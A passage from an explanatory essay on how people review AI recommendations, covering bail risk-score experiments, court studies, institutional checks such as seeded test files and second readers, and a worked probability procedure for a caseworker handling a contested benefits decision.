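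An older legal argument also supports forming one's own view first. In 2017 an English judge, Mr Justice Popplewell, considered how much arbitrators may leave to tribunal secretaries, their assistants. As Addleshaw Goddard recounts, he called the tribunal's decision-making function "non-delegable and personal" and warned of a "real danger of inappropriate influence" on it. An AI's recommendation poses the same danger if the arbitrator reads it before the evidence.

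### Judges who see risk scores

The best experiment with a real court found that a risk score changed few decisions and didn't measurably improve them. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either required cash bail or released the defendant without it. One formula used the defendant's age and criminal record to rate the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a second turned the ratings into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw the ratings and recommendation.

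| | Not shown to the judge | Shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendations raised the judge's rate of agreement with them by only 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%. The judge's decisions usually matched the recommendations even when they were hidden, so a high agreement rate does not by itself show heavy reliance.

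Measuring the judge's errors is harder, because nobody can observe what a defendant who had to pay bail would have done without it. The judge can err by releasing someone who then causes trouble, which is visible, or by requiring bail from someone who would have caused none. The number of errors of the second kind is the number of defendants who would have caused no trouble if released, minus the number of those the judge did release. Random assignment makes the unknown total about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when comparing their error rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates.

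Following every recommendation would have produced significantly more errors about missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly by requiring bail from people who didn't need it. The judge's many overrides therefore improved the decisions overall.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on risk scores in criminal courts, most of it American. They find that the scores have at most a modest effect on decisions, and they find no sign that judges over-rely on them. But a judge who overrides many recommendations may still accept most of the wrong ones, so a high override rate doesn't rule out over-reliance. Judges have good reason to override the scores, which are weak predictors. Six tools for pretrial decisions had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73, and very few studies of these kinds of tools report their calibration.

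Some courts may rely too little on risk tools. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials in one US state. Judges there routinely ignored a risk tool they called "useless" and "a waste of time". Some didn't know their court was supposed to use it. Whether ignoring a tool does harm depends on its quality. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a better algorithm, making bail decisions alone, could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

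In Virginia, risk scores seem to have had more influence. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions, in which recommendations made low-risk offenders significantly more likely to avoid jail. The study was observational, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the effect. Stevenson and Doleac, who also studied Virginia, found that the recommendations' influence declined over time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that how closely judges follow a score may also depend on the design of the trial. A court that shows scores in every case may therefore not get the same result as Dane County.

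The most useful finding for a reviewer is that overrides seem to help when they rest on information that predicts the outcome. In a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some judges did better than the algorithm and others did worse, though both groups used information beyond the score. Those who did better were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. With so few judges, this is suggestive at best.

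In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive a generative AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. The assistant searched court rulings and laws and wrote answers with citations. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases per district each year. That figure doesn't measure whether the judges noticed when the assistant was wrong.

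In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a person, but the gap disappeared if a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. A procedure can therefore seem fair even if the reviewer adds almost nothing, so public opinion may put little pressure on institutions to find out whether the review helps.

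### What an institution can do

An agency first has to choose which cases reach a reviewer. Letting the AI decide cases it is confident about raised accuracy in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, but in the EU this may conflict with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. That article restricts fully automated decisions, with exceptions for consent, contracts and laws that provide safeguards. Adding a person may not be enough to comply. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. Under that ruling, a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the score, even when a person could decide otherwise.

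No matter which cases the AI decides alone, reviewers should see contested cases, cases with scores near the threshold, and types of case where the AI has a poor record. They also need a random sample of the rest, because some wrong decisions go uncontested.

The agency can measure vigilance by mixing in old files whose true outcomes it knows, some of them with wrong recommendations. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The agency also has to include files with correct recommendations, because otherwise a caseworker who overrides everything would get a perfect score. With both kinds, it can calculate her sensitivity (how well she tells right recommendations from wrong ones) and her acceptance criterion (how readily she accepts them). It should tell staff that the test files exist and make sure that rulings on them don't affect real claimants.

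A few seeded errors provide little evidence about how well one person catches errors. If a caseworker catches 12 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If ten caseworkers together catch 120 out of 200, the range for the group is about 53% to 67%, so the method is better for judging a working arrangement than for ranking staff. The seeds also have to resemble real errors. Errors found in random audits are better seeds than errors found because somebody objected, which may be unusually easy to spot. Seeded errors should also be rare, because too many could make a caseworker overly suspicious of the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, even one seeded error in every 50 files raises the error rate she sees from 5% to about 7%, which could have this effect to a slight degree.

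A second reader who hasn't seen the AI's answer can catch errors that the first reviewer accepts. Article 14 requires two people to verify separately any match made by certain biometric identification systems, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, but it doesn't require either of them to judge without seeing the system's answer. The puzzle solvers described earlier accepted 79.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers. If two reviewers each did the same, about 64% of wrong answers would get past both if their mistakes were independent, and more would if the same things misled them. If the second reader judged without seeing the AI's answer and was independently right 80% of the time, about 16% would get past both.

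But such a reader will also disagree with many right answers. The table applies the same 80% accuracy to the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, assuming that the reader's errors are unrelated to the AI's errors and to who objects.

| | All 1,000 decisions | 58 contested decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader disagrees with the AI | 230 | 24 |
| AI is wrong in those cases | 40 (17%) | 16 (68%) |

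When a second reader checks every decision, the AI is right in most of the disagreements, so resolving them takes a lot of work and yields few corrections. Using second readers only for contested cases is more efficient. But even when the second reader agrees with a contested recommendation, it is only about 88% likely to be right, just below the agency's 90% threshold for stopping payments.

The agency should also publish the AI's accuracy for each score and type of case. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for specific groups of people, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, but a provider's figures may come from a different population from the agency's. The agency can check them by investigating a random sample. If 95 out of 100 audited recommendations are right, the true accuracy is probably between 89% and 98%. That sample is too small to show that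 the accuracy exceeds a 90% threshold, and collecting a large enough one for a rare type of case may take several years of audits.

Finally, the agency can protect time for review. It can allow more than five minutes for each contested file and stop counting escalated files against a caseworker's targets. Time stamps can help it find rulings made too quickly for anyone to have read the evidence.

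### A procedure for one contested decision

Suppose the AI flags a claimant's $1,800 cash deposit as undeclared wages and recommends stopping her payments, with a confidence score of 95%. She objects that the money was a loan from her sister. The caseworker could handle the objection in eight steps.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record your own view and how sure you are | Tested with AI advice | Deciding first reduced over-reliance but hardly changed accuracy |
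| 2. Ask which cases the score's accuracy comes from | Reasoned | A score can be calibrated overall and wrong for one type of case |
| 3. Adjust for the objection | Reasoned | People contest wrong decisions more often than right ones |
| 4. Seek one piece of evidence the AI did not use | Reasoned | Independent evidence adds the most information |
| 5. State what would make the AI wrong | Borrowed from other research | "Consider the opposite" reduced bias in a study without AI |
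| 6. Apply the cost threshold | Reasoned | Decision theory |
| 7. Write reasons that do not cite the score | Borrowed from other research | Expecting to justify a decision can improve it; leaving out the score is reasoned |
| 8. Defer or escalate if still unsure | Reasoned | More evidence can be worth a delay |

The procedure as a whole is untested. It could make caseworkers more suspicious without making them more accurate, or they could fill in the steps after they have decided. An agency could test it by randomly assigning some caseworkers to use it and comparing how well the two groups tell right recommendations from wrong ones on files with known outcomes.

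In step 1, the caseworker reads the bank records and the claimant's declaration with the AI's score and explanation hidden. She writes that the deposit is 60% likely to be wages. Her estimate isn't fully independent, because she already knows from the objection what the AI recommended. She also shouldn't multiply her odds by the AI's, since both rest largely on the same bank records. The estimate's main use is as a later check on her reasoning. If she ends up far from 60%, she should be able to name the evidence that changed her mind.

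For step 2, she looks up the agency's accuracy figures. Recommendations marked 95% are right 95% of the time overall, but only 90% of the time when the deposit was in cash, so she starts from 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If the agency has only the vendor's figure, measured on another population, she has no reliable starting probability and must rely on the evidence itself.

Step 3 adjusts for the objection. If people contest wrong decisions ten times as often as right ones, as in the earlier example, the odds that the recommendation is right fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, a probability of about 47%. The ratio of ten is invented, and a real agency would have to estimate its own by auditing uncontested cases.

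Step 4 is to look for evidence that the AI lacked, such as the sister's bank statement or an employer's wage records. The caseworker should ask how much more likely that evidence would be if the AI were right than if it were wrong. She can only estimate this ratio, but even a rough estimate shows whether the evidence is strong enough to matter.

| What she finds | Assumed strength | Chance the AI is right |
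|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | 47% |
| The sister withdrew $1,800 that day | 20 times as likely if the AI is wrong | 4% |
| An employer paid the claimant $1,800 in cash that day | 30 times as likely if the AI is right | 96% |

In step 5, she writes down what could make the AI wrong, such as an employer's record that refers to someone with the same name. If she is inclined to override the AI, she should also ask what would make it right. Perhaps the claimant works at a café the sister owns, and the withdrawal could have been her wages. Jovchevski and colleagues propose building this kind of "epistemic friction" into software. One of their two tools uses "defeaters", a philosophers' term for information that undermines the grounds for a belief.

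In step 6, the caseworker compares the result with the agency's 90% threshold. The employer's record is enough to stop the payments, but the AI's score alone is not. To get from 47% to 90%, the caseworker needs evidence that is at least ten times as likely to exist if the AI is right as if it is wrong.

In step 7, the caseworker gives the evidence as her reason: "An employer's records show a cash payment of $1,800 on the date of the deposit." The claimant can dispute that record in a way she can't dispute a score of "95%". If the caseworker can't justify the ruling without the score, she isn't ready to stop the payments. The file should separately record what the AI recommended and when the caseworker saw it, so that leaving the score out of the reasons doesn't hide the AI's role and a tribunal can see which evidence is independent of the AI.

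Step 8 applies if the evidence is missing or contradictory. Suppose the caseworker has found nothing new, and the AI is 47% likely to be right. Overriding it now has an expected harm of 0.47 units. If waiting for an employer's records would reveal the wages in half the cases where there were any, it would prevent about 0.24 units of that harm. Waiting is worthwhile if it causes less harm than it prevents, counting both the extra work and any overpayments in the meantime. If the evidence conflicts, the caseworker should pass the file to a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

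### The five-minute version

Some of the arithmetic is the same for every file, so the agency can do it in advance. This card again uses the invented ratio of ten.

| Accuracy at this score for this type of case | Chance the AI is right if the claimant objects |
|---|---|
| 90% | 47% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 98% | 83% |
| 99% | 91% |

With the card, the caseworker can reduce the procedure to four steps:

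1. Spend two minutes on the objection and the disputed bank entry with the score hidden, then write down a ruling and how sure you are.
2. Look up the score on the card.
3. Spend two minutes checking the likeliest way for the AI to be wrong, using evidence it didn't have if possible.
4. Stop the payments only if the evidence reaches the threshold, and give the reason in one sentence. Otherwise continue them or escalate the file.

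The first step has some support from the experiment with imaginary aliens, in which people working with timers accepted bad advice less often if they had answered before seeing it. The other three steps and the time limits come from reasoning, not experiments. The file of a claimant with six bank accounts takes more than two minutes to review, so the caseworker should escalate a file like that at the start instead of rushing through the steps.
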